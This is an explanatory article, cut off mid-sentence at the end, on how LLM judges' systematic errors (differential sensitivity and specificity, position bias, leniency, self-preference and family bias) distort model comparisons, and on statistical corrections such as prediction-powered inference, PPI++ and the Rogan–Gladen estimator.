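# LLM-judge biases that differ across the models being compared

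## LLM judges, human labels and how one corrects the other

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares models' answers in place of a human. Judges are cheap to run, so a developer can use one to grade thousands of answers instead of the few hundred that human graders would get through. Some of a judge's errors are systematic. It may favour long answers, a certain style of formatting, or answers that it generated itself. If the models differ in these respects, the errors raise one model's score more than another's, and a ranking based on the scores can be wrong.

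Developers usually correct an LLM judge's bias with human labels, which are people's verdicts on individual answers. They treat the labels as the truth. People label a few hundred answers, and the developer compares those labels with the judge's scores on the same answers, then uses the difference to correct the judge's average score on the remaining answers. This works only if the judge makes much the same errors on the labelled answers as on the unlabelled ones.

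In a simple example, a developer wants to know the true accuracy, θ, of one evaluated model (the model whose answers are being judged). θ is the share of the model's answers that people would call correct. The judge marks 10,000 of the answers as correct or incorrect. People label another 200, which the judge also scores, and these 200 form the calibration set. In a head-to-head evaluation, the developer instead wants to know a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which people prefer the model's answer to a rival's.

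A judge's bias for a model is the average of the judge score minus the human score over that model's answers. The bias is model-dependent if it differs between the models being evaluated.

### What a judge's average score measures

Two numbers describe a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Sensitivity (q1) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and specificity (q0) is the share of incorrect answers it rejects.

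An answer can earn the mark "correct" by two routes. A share θ of all answers really are correct, and the judge accepts q1 of those. The other 1 − θ are incorrect, and the judge lets through 1 − q0 of those by mistake. Adding the two gives the expected judge score p:

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Collecting the terms in θ turns this into a straight line:

p = (1 − q0) + J·θ, where J = q0 + q1 − 1

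J is Youden's J, an index that medical statisticians use to rate diagnostic tests. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts correct and incorrect answers at the same rate. When J is 0, θ drops out of the formula. For example, a judge that accepts every answer has a q1 of 1 and a q0 of 0, so every model scores 100%.

Now let q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, the running example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). If the model's true accuracy is 0.70, the expected judge score is 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.72. The judge bias for this model is only +0.02, even though the judge is wrong on 16% of the answers, because the correct answers it rejects (7% of the total) nearly offset the incorrect ones it accepts (9%).

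The offset depends on θ. With the same judge, a model whose true accuracy is 0.30 would score 0.48, and a model at 0.90 would score 0.84. Lee and colleagues point out that this judge overstates accuracy below θ = 0.75 and understates it above. A small bias at one level of accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the judge is good.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the formula also applies to win rates. In that case, θ is the share of prompts on which people prefer model A, and q1 and q0 are the judge's rates of agreement with people when people prefer A and when they do not. Fiedler also observes that it has become common to report raw judge scores with neither a correction nor a confidence interval.

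### Three corrections

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They designed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a great many machine predictions. In one of their applications, on protein structure, predictions cut the number of labelled data points needed to establish an association from 799 to 316. For an average such as accuracy, the estimate is

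PPI = mean judge score on the unlabelled answers + mean residual on the calibration set

where the residual is the human label minus the judge's score. In the example one would expect 140 correct answers among the 200 labelled ones. The judge rejects 14 of them, each a residual of +1. It accepts 18 of the 60 incorrect answers, each a residual of −1. All other residuals are zero, so the mean residual is −4/200 = −0.02, and PPI gives 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70. (In a real sample the counts would wobble around these values.) Nothing in the calculation uses q1 or q0, and it works just as well for scores on a scale of 1 to 5.

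Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ that sets how far to rely on the judge:

PPI++ = mean human label + λ × (mean judge score on the unlabelled answers − mean judge score on the calibration set)

At λ = 1 this is PPI, and at λ = 0 it is just the average of the human labels. The best λ for estimating a mean is Cov(human label, judge score) / ((1 + r) × Var(judge score)), where r is the number of labelled answers divided by the number of unlabelled ones. In the example it is about 0.61. It is well below 1 because an answer the judge accepts has an 87.5% chance of being correct, while one it rejects has a 25% chance. The difference between these chances is 0.625, whereas plain PPI gives the judge's verdict a weight of 1.

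Rogan and Gladen published the third correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the judge-score formula for θ:

Rogan–Gladen = (p + q0 − 1) / J

With the example's numbers, this is (0.72 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.70. In practice, p comes from the 10,000 unlabelled answers, while q1 and q0 come from the calibration set. Dividing by J magnifies errors in the judge's average, so an error of 0.01 becomes an error of 0.017 in the estimate when J is 0.6, and 0.05 when J is 0.2. Fiedler gives the general rule that the variance of the estimate grows as 1/J². Measuring q1 and q0 on one model's answers and applying them to another's is sound only if both numbers are the same for the two models.

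### Confidence intervals and coverage

All three corrections would have given somewhat different estimates if people had labelled a different 200 answers. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, and its coverage is the share of repeated studies in which the range contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. To check this, researchers need to know the true value, so they use either a simulation or a dataset that people have labelled in full, and hide most of the labels in that dataset.

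For PPI the 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the residuals / m + variance of the judge scores / N)

with m labelled and N unlabelled answers. The table applies this formula and its counterparts for the other methods to the running example, with m = 200 and N = 10,000.

| Method | Expected estimate | Half-width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 0.72 | 0.009 |
| Human labels only | 0.70 | 0.064 |
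| PPI | 0.70 | 0.056 |
| PPI++ | 0.70 | 0.051 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.70 | 0.083 |

The raw judge score has by far the narrowest interval, about 0.711 to 0.729, but it would contain the true 0.70 in fewer than 1% of repeated studies. Collecting more judge scores lowers that percentage further, because the interval shrinks around 0.72. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge with 1,000 test answers and 200 labels, 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. Intervals around the raw score had near-zero coverage at all but a few levels, while coverage for their Rogan–Gladen intervals stayed close to 95% throughout.

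PPI++ gives a somewhat narrower interval than human labels alone. Matching its half-width without the judge would take about 316 human labels, roughly 116 more than were used here. More judge scores would hardly help. Even with a million of them, the half-width would still be 0.050, because the remaining uncertainty is about the judge's errors, and only more human labels can reduce it.

The Rogan–Gladen interval, however, is wider than the interval from human labels alone, because the judge in the example isn't accurate enough for the correction to help. Lee and colleagues worked out when their version of the correction does better than using the same labels directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, and even then the correction helps only when the evaluated model's accuracy is in a middle range. When both are 0.9, that range is roughly 0.17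 to 0.83.

### The condition behind PPI's guarantee

Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that PPI intervals reach their stated coverage in large samples, whatever the quality of the predictions. A poor judge makes the interval wider but not invalid. The proof assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items are independent draws from one distribution, so the labelled answers must be a random sample of the answers the developer wants to evaluate.

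PPI subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set from its average score on the other answers, so the calibration set must be representative of those answers. If people labelled only the answers that users had complained about, the judge's average error on them might differ from its average error on the rest, and the correction would be off by the difference. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes this condition as largely untestable from the data and advises analysts to ensure it through study design. A developer who controls the labelling can do this easily by choosing the 200 answers at random. In a comparison of two models, the condition must hold separately for each model's answers.

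Song and colleagues' second requirement is that the predictor be built without the labelled data. The obvious way to break this rule with an LLM judge is to rewrite its prompt until the judge agrees with the 200 human labels, and then use the same 200 to measure its errors. The residuals will be too small and the interval too narrow.

Rogan–Gladen instead assumes that q1 and q0 are the same on the calibration set as on the unlabelled answers. The share of correct answers may differ between the two sets.

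### Where the corrections are in use, and how they compare

Song and colleagues name the evaluation of language models as one of the main uses of PPI, alongside biomedical cohorts and satellite monitoring. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, applied PPI++ to search engines at Amazon, measuring the share of relevant products among the top few results. On a public shopping benchmark, 30 human-labelled queries alone gave a standard error of 4.45 percentage points, and adding judge scores on 60,000 further queries reduced it to 3.50. Adding 3,000 queries instead of 60,000 gave nearly the same result, as the formula implies. In a production system, the method identified the best of three variants from 100 human labels and 8,400 judge scores, and a live test on customers confirmed the order. The uncorrected judge scores did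 not separate the three. This is a single deployment, but few studies of judges check their results against customer behaviour.

For yes-or-no verdicts, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, when the three methods' assumptions hold, PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance possible in large samples. PPI comes next, and Rogan–Gladen ranks behind PPI unless the judge is perfect. This is partly because Rogan–Gladen uses the labels only to estimate q1 and q0. It ignores that the share of correct answers in a random calibration set is itself an estimate of θ, which PPI++ relies on when the judge is weak. In their simulations with 2,000 answers, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++ when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6. For graded scores, a flexible regression of human label on judge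 score can give narrower intervals than PPI++.

Plain PPI can also do worse than human labels alone. According to Song and colleagues, with few labels relative to judge scores, this happens when the variance of the judge's scores is more than twice their covariance with the labels. For a judge that accepts about as many answers as are truly correct, that means a J below one half.

Judges that weak are fairly easy to find. Chen and colleagues used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, on three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with a rival. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had estimated J values between 0.14 and 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits with 10% of the votes as labels, the 90% intervals had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Coverage was near 90% for PPI++ and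 higher for the other two. Lee and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena but got much narrower Rogan–Gladen intervals, 0.18 to 0.27 at the 95% level, for six older models against randomly chosen opponents. Those contests were probably easier to judge, and a larger calibration set may also have helped.

Although the PPI++ figures look good beside those for Rogan–Gladen, on these data the judges added no visible precision to the human labels. Ten per cent of the votes is 41 to 49 labels per pairing, and a textbook 90% interval from that many human labels alone is about 0.24 to 0.26 wide when the win rate is near one half. This agrees with Song and colleagues' result for normally distributed data, that PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the correlation between judge and human exceeds 1/√(m − 2), where m is the number of human labels. For 49 labels the threshold is 0.15, and the correlation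 was about that low in three of the six combinations of judge and pairing.

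## When a judge's errors cancel between models and when they do not

A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better can tolerate a biased judge, provided the bias is much the same for both. Write b(m) for the judge bias for model m. Model A's judge score is then its true accuracy plus b(A), and B's is its true accuracy plus b(B). Subtracting one from the other gives

measured gap = true gap + b(A) − b(B)

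so the comparison is wrong by b(A) − b(B). A judge that overrates both models by 0.20 still measures the gap correctly. A judge that is exactly right about A and overrates B by 0.11 picks the wrong winner if A's true lead is 0.10.

### Three kinds of error

Suppose model A has a true accuracy of 0.70 and model B has a true accuracy of 0.60. The least harmful judge error is an offset shared by both models. If people and the judge instead graded each answer from 0 to 1, the average human grades might be 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B. A judge that marked every answer 0.05 too high would give the models average scores of 0.75 and 0.65, and the gap would still be 0.10.

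A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts cannot score an answer slightly too high, and its bias, as shown earlier, changes with the model's accuracy. It comes closest to treating two models equally when it has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models' answers. With sensitivity q1 = 0.9 and specificity q0 = 0.7, the judge-score formula gives 0.72 for A and 0.66 for B. The biases of +0.02 and +0.06 do not cancel, so the gap between the models shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06.

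Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy* that when a judge has the same error rates on both models, the measured gap between them is J times the true gap. The better model stays ahead as long as J is positive. If J is negative, the order reverses, but the developer can correct this by flipping every verdict, as von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*. A J between 0 and 1 shrinks the gap, which then takes more data to detect. Von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues calculate that 1,000 error-free ratings can reliably separate two systems about 4 percentage points apart. With an automatic metric that is right 70% of the time on both good and bad outputs (a J of 0.4), the systems must be about 10 points apart.

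A judge whose error rates differ between models can rank the worse model first. Suppose the judge's specificity falls to 0.5 on B's answers, perhaps because B's wrong answers sound more convincing. B now scores 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.74 and beats A. With 10,000 separate answers from each model, the 95% interval for B's apparent lead runs from about 0.008 to 0.032, so a developer would report a statistically significant win for the worse model.

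| Judge's errors | Score for A | Score for B | Measured gap (true gap +0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every grade 0.05 too high | 0.75 | 0.65 | +0.10 |
| q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7 for both | 0.72 | 0.66 | +0.06 |
| The same, but q0 = 0.5 on B's answers | 0.72 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| The same, but q0 = 0.5 on A's answers | 0.78 | 0.66 | +0.12 |

The last row is a reminder that model-dependent error rates can also exaggerate a real lead.

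How far the rates must diverge to reverse the order depends on the share of answers each error can affect. Only 40% of B's answers are incorrect, so specificity on B's answers would have to fall by 0.15, from 0.70 to 0.55, to close the remaining gap of 0.06. A drop in sensitivity of only about 0.09 on A's answers would also close it, because 70% of them are correct. With a weaker judge, smaller changes are enough to close the gap. If J were 0.2, the gap under shared rates would be 0.02, and a fall of 0.05 in specificity on B's answers would erase it.

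The guarantee that shared error rates preserve the order of the models holds for yes-or-no verdicts but can fail for finer grades. Suppose answers deserve a 1, a 2 or a 3, and the judge is right on average about the 1s and 3s but gives the 2s an average of 2.8. A model whose answers are half 1s and half 3s averages 2.0 from both people and the judge. A second model, with 90% 2s and 10% 1s, deserves an average of 1.9 but gets 2.62 from the judge. The judge reverses the order of the two models even though it grades equally good answers the same way whichever model wrote them.

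### A reversal on real answers

Fiedler found that LLM judges reversed the ranking of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Scored against the exam's answer key, with no human labels, Gemma was right on 76.6% of the test questions and Qwen on 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points for Gemma. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma scored 69.9% and Qwen 82.6%, which put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also underrated Gemma 3, placing it 11.5 points behind Qwen, even though the two Gemma models belong to the same family.

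The judge's errors differed between the two models mainly in sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, while its specificity was poor for both (0.40 and 0.35). The set-up may explain part of this gap. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and led to the correct option, whereas under the answer key a correct letter counts however the model reached it. People who read Gemma's reasoning might also have rejected some of it, in which case the judge's bias would be smaller when measured against human labels than against the key.

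Fiedler's results for other subjects include two comparisons that were almost exactly right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large measured a gap of +0.025, close to the true gap of +0.026, although it substantially overrated both models. Its J was only 0.14 for one model and 0.18 for the other, so if its error rates had been the same for both, it would have measured a gap of less than 0.005. The differences between its error rates happened to make up for this shrinkage. Gemma 4 31B had a much higher J on the same answers but measured −0.040. On engineering questions, Gemma 4 31B matched the true gap of +0.012, while Mistral Large measured +0.093. An accurate comparison is therefore poor evidence that a judge's errors are the same for both models, and gives little reason to trust the judge on another pair.

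### The same distinction in epidemiology

Epidemiologists face this problem whenever they use an imperfect test to compare two groups of people. They call the misclassification non-differential if the test's error rates are the same in both groups, and differential if the rates differ. Non-differential errors in a yes-or-no outcome usually pull the estimated effect towards zero, whereas differential errors can push it in either direction, according to *Sources of Systematic Error or Bias*, a University of North Carolina teaching text (Alexander, Lopes et al., 2015).

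In *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues (2023) use the same formula as the one for judge scores, with vaccinated and unvaccinated people in place of models A and B. They first simulated studies in which the test never gave a false positive. When it caught 97.5% of infections among the vaccinated and 92.5% among the unvaccinated, the vaccine looked less effective than it was, with an odds ratio typically 9% too high. With the two sensitivities swapped, the odds ratio was typically 4% too low. A false-positive rate of just 1% in both groups could cause a larger error, raising the typical odds ratio by 8% to 38%, because few of the vaccinated people were infected and there were many chances for a false positive. The same should hold for an LLM judge that looks for rare safety violations, where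 even a low rate of false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

Whitcomb and Naimi (2021) caution that error rates that are equal on average can differ by chance in any one study. In their example, the true risk ratio is 2.00. A test that classifies exactly 90% of people correctly in both groups gives 1.83, but if chance makes it 92% in one group and 87% in the other, the result is 2.04. Similarly, a judge whose error rates are equal on average can misstate a close comparison on a few hundred answers, though a larger sample reduces this kind of error.

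Two studies suggest that LLM judges' differential errors often favour the stronger model. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was good at spotting weak models' wrong answers but accepted too many wrong answers from strong models. Its judgements were checked against a panel of judge models with reference answers, not against human labels. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) examined mathematics problems that exactly one of two models had answered correctly. Judges' accuracy was sometimes nearly 100% when the stronger model was correct, and often below 20% when the weaker one was. Errors like these widen the measured gap between a strong and a weak model but preserve their order, as in the last row of the table. Consistent with this, most of the judges in *Great Models Think Alike* ranked the models correctly. The risk of a wrong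 ranking is greater between models of similar accuracy, where a judge's impression of which is stronger may rest on something other than correctness.

### Agreement with people, and the direction of errors

Developers often check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, but a judge with high agreement can still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and model B answers 60% correctly. One judge makes no mistakes on A's answers and accepts every correct answer from B, but also accepts 30% of B's incorrect ones. It agrees with people on 100% of A's answers and 88% of B's, or 94% overall, yet it scores B at 0.72 and A at 0.70. A second judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.7 for both models. It agrees with people only 70% of the time, but it correctly ranks A first, by 0.58 to 0.54.

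In practice, judges that agree weakly with humans can still rank models well. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that several judges gave scores far from the human ones, but most judges' rankings of nine models correlated above 0.7 with the human ranking.

Choosing a judge by its accuracy can mislead even when each judge's error rates are the same for every model. Collot and colleagues describe two judges of safety violations, tested on answers of which 8.3% broke the rules. One was right 90% of the time with a J of 0.49, and the other 85% of the time with a J of 0.61. The second judge preserves more of the true gap between models, but accuracy favours the first because it raises fewer false alarms on the harmless answers, which are the great majority. Choosing judges by J fixes this, but a J averaged over many models' answers can't show that a judge is harsher on one of them. In their simulations,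 Collot and colleagues give each judge the same error rates on every model, but they advise including several models' answers in the labelled set so that model-specific biases can show up.

von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Favi-Score*, propose measuring the direction of a metric's errors directly. They call a tilt towards one system favoritism. (Machine-translation researchers have a related notion, the "system dependence" of *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024).) The Favi-Score applies to head-to-head comparisons that end in a win, a loss or a tie. Turning a loss for A into a win counts +2, because it moves A's margin of wins over losses by two. Turning a loss into a tie, or a tie into a win, counts +1, and errors in B's favour count negatively. The score is the average over all errors, so it runs from −2 to 2:

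Favi-Score = (metric's margin − human margin) / number of errors

In a hypothetical set of 300 human comparisons, systems A and B each win 100 and tie the other 100. If a metric turns ten of A's losses into wins, its Favi-Score is 2 and A has a false margin of 20. If it also turns ten of A's wins into losses, it has made twice as many errors, but the score is 0 and the margin is correct again.

The score is an average per error, so the shift in the margin between the models is the score multiplied by the error rate. A score of 2 with 1% errors shifts the margin by 2 percentage points, while a score of 0.2 with 40% errors shifts it by 8. The score also can't distinguish favoritism from errors that merely shrink the margin. If people prefer A on 60% of prompts and B on the rest, a judge that errs on 20% of prompts regardless of which model people prefer will wrongly give B 12% of all prompts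 and A 8%. That judge has a Favi-Score of −0.4, even though it treats the two models identically.

von Däniken and colleagues applied the score to chatbots, summarisers and translation systems, with human ratings as the truth. Every metric they tested showed some favoritism. Across pairs of systems, its correlation with answer-by-answer agreement was −0.01, so how often a metric erred was almost no guide to which way its errors leaned. Pairs that the metric put in the wrong order tended to have larger Favi-Scores, but the correlation was modest (−0.25). These were mostly older, purpose-built metrics, with GPT-3.5 as the one general language model, so the results say little about how strongly current LLM judges lean.

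### Noise, position and differences between judges

Random noise in a judge's verdicts is less likely to change the models' ranking. It averages out over many answers in graded scores, but in yes-or-no verdicts it shrinks the gap between models, because flipping a random share e of the verdicts multiplies J by 1 − 2e. In the running example, flipping 10% of the verdicts would lower J from 0.6 to 0.48, and A would still lead by 0.048.

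Position bias is a judge's preference for the answer shown first, or for the one shown second. It can reverse a comparison if one model's answer always appears in the same position. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) models the bias as a fixed amount added to the log-odds of choosing the first answer. Suppose a judge would choose A on 62% of prompts without this bias, and the bias is strong, at 2 units. The judge chooses A 92% of the time when A comes first and 18% of the time when A comes second. Randomizing the order gives an average of 55%, which identifies the right winner but understates the margin. For this reason, *DIAL* estimates the bias separately for each judge instead of averaging the two orders. Cai and colleagues also stress that a judge without position bias can still disagree systematically with people.

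Judges also differ in leniency. A judge's leniency cancels if it scores all the models and is equally lenient to each, because it then shifts every score by the same amount. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and score all five sets of answers from 1 to 10. Three different models came first, depending on the judge, whereas judges that differed only in leniency would have produced the same ranking, apart from sampling noise. Part of the difference between judges was in how much they compressed the scores. Qwen 2.5 7B scored all five models between 7.87 and 8.02, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 spread them from 5.99 to 8.68.

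Compression can't explain why GPT-5.2 scored itself 0.47 points ahead of Gemini 3 Flash when each of the other four judges put Gemini ahead by 0.11 to 0.19. To correct for this, Zhu and colleagues rotate the judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers. With five judge calls per question, the top model differed from the full panel's choice 20% of the time under rotation, compared with 51% with a single judge. However, this measures agreement with the panel's own average, which retains any error that all five judges share. Without human labels, we can't tell from the scores whether GPT-5.2 overrates its own answers or the other four judges underrate them.

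## How much judges favour answers from themselves and related models

Self-preference means that a judge scores its own answers higher than their quality, as people see it, warrants. A model that writes better answers than its rivals should score its own answers higher, so measuring self-preference requires comparing the judge's score for its own answer with its score for another model's answer that people consider equally good. Family bias is the same excess for answers from related models, usually those from the same developer.

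### Separating bias from quality

Suppose people give model A's answers an average grade of 0.75 and model B's answers 0.65. Model A, acting as the judge, gives its own answers 0.85 and B's answers 0.70. A's scores put it ahead by 0.15, but its real lead is 0.10. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a reference judgment from the judge's score for its own answers, which here gives 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10. That figure includes A's general leniency, because A also overrates B's answers by 0.05. Subtracting this leaves 0.05, the amount by which A's scores overstate its lead over B.

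Even the remaining 0.05 may not depend on who wrote the answers. If A exaggerates every difference in quality by half, it would score any two models with a real gap of 0.10 as 0.15 apart. If A instead shrinks differences to 80% of their true size, the real gap would appear as 0.08, and self-preference would have to account for the other 0.07 of the 0.15.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate these effects with a regression, which in simplified form is

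judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a related model wrote it) + error

Here β measures how strongly the judge's scores follow quality, γ is self-preference and λ is family bias. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers. Three trained raters also graded every answer on up to six qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness.

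GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured related models, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. These effects were small, around 0.02, when most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were also only about 0.02 apart, so using either as the judge could decide which ranked first.

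Noisy human grades make the regression's estimate of β too low, so some of a judge's real lead in quality ends up in γ. The raters' chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.28, partly because most answers got high marks, which left little variation to agree on. However, Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human grades with scores from a family of judges left out of the analysis.

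The regression also assumes that, apart from self-preference, the judge and the raters have the same tastes. If a judge likes long answers more than people do but writes short ones, γ will understate its self-preference. Adding a term for length barely changed the estimates here. The data are from November 2024, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in current models.

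### Tasks with an answer key

On mathematics or programming problems, an answer key or automatic tests can replace human labels. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. They counted a judge's preference for its own answer as legitimate when only that answer was correct, and as harmful when only the other answer was correct.

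When strong judges preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. On the mathematics problems where only one answer was correct, 96.6% of Qwen2.5 72B's choices of its own answer were correct. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because its own answer was seldom the wrong one. For example, if its answer were correct on 960 of 1,000 such problems, and it chose that answer on all of those and on 34 of the other 40, then 960 of its 994 choices of its own answer would be correct.

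The same bias would lower a stronger rival's score far more. If the rival were right on half of the 1,000 problems and the judge still chose its own wrong answers 86% of the time, the judge would award itself 93% of the problems instead of 50%. The models in Chen and colleagues' comparison were mostly weaker than this judge, so the rate might differ against an equally strong model. Still, when a judge picks its own wrong answer, the rival loses credit only if the rival was right, and better rivals are right more often.

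Chen and colleagues' test doesn't distinguish between a judge choosing a wrong answer because it wrote that answer and choosing it because the problem was too hard to judge. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control in which they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, kept the correct rival answer, and asked the judge to choose again. How much more often the judge chooses its own wrong answer than the other model's is a better measure of self-preference.

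They repeated four earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues', with 16 models. On average, only 10.4% of the self-preference in those studies exceeded the control. The results differed greatly between judges and tasks, as this selection shows.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for another model's wrong answer | Difference (points) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
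| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 | 145 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, general knowledge | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |

In the top three rows, about a third of the original self-preference remains. Judges with negative differences lower the overall average, so 10.4% is a poor estimate for any particular judge. Strong judges make few mistakes to test, so some of the largest differences are based on only 20 to 60 questions.

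Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they wrote out their reasoning before choosing. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from this proposed remedy, and self-preference tended to rise for Qwen judges.

### Answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for pairs of answers of about equal quality because open-ended questions have no answer key. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Human experts agreed with 79.8% of these classifications on deliberately difficult cases.

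Each of the 20 models then chose twice between its own answer and an equal one, with the order swapped the second time. The table gives the share of pairs in which a judge chose its own answer both times, along with a baseline from pairs that other models wrote. Yang and colleagues calculated the baseline by designating one answer in each of those pairs and counting how often the judge chose it both times.

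| Judge | Chose itself both times | Baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.8% | 10.5% | −9.7 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 judges significantly favoured themselves and nine significantly favoured others. A judge's family did not reliably predict which it would favour. DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured itself by 22.6 points, while DeepSeek-R1 favoured others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative result, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet had favoured itself in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data. DeepSeek-R1 seldom made the same choice in both orders, so its baseline was only 10.5% and its difference could not fall below −10.5 points.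 Its result was close to that limit.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Their formula includes every pair of other models twice, with each answer as the designated one in turn, so the baseline is half the rate at which the judge makes the same choice in both orders. The baseline therefore doesn't depend on what kind of answer the judge likes, and a judge that likes long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. This matters little to a developer, who needs to remove the unearned advantage whatever its cause, but it weakens the claim that these judges favour answers because they wrote them.

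The choice of reference can change the sign of the result. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge one another's answers on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. They compared each model's win rate under its own judging with its average under the other nine. GPT-4o gave itself a win rate of 0.26, while the others gave it 0.42. GLM-4-Flash gave itself 0.34, while the others gave it 0.18. *UDA* reports these differences as relative changes of −38% and +90%, but both are 16 percentage points.

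GPT-4o underrated itself compared with other judges, whereas Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that it overrated itself compared with people. The tasks and scoring methods also differed, so the results need not conflict. The error may also lie with the other judges rather than GPT-4o, as with GPT-5.2's scores for itself in the earlier panel.

### Which models should benefit, and by how much

Researchers have proposed several causes of self-preference, and each would benefit a different set of models. One is that a judge recognizes its own writing. As Chen and colleagues recount, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that models that were better at recognizing their own text also favoured it more. If recognition were the only cause, a judge would favour only its own model and any related models whose text it mistakes for its own.

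Roytburg and colleagues re-examined the news summaries from that early work, using GPT-5's verdicts in place of human labels. On one of the two sets, GPT-4 gave 47% of its votes to its own summary when that was the worse one, compared with 70% to another model's summary when that was the worse one. Results were similar on the other set and for GPT-3.5. A judge may still recognize its own text, but these data show no excess self-preference that recognition could explain.

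Judges may also favour text that they find probable. Spiliopoulou and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which LLM judges gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A judge's own answers usually have low perplexity for it, so they should benefit most, but answers from any model that writes similarly should benefit to some degree. Length and style could account for part of this effect. None of the studies described here measures how many points a given difference in perplexity is worth, so the size of each model's advantage is unknown.

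Shared mistakes can favour a model without any preference for its writing. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Kim and colleagues then treated one model's answers as the key for marking the others, so that

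error in a model's measured accuracy = share of questions where both give the same wrong answer − share where only the evaluated model is right

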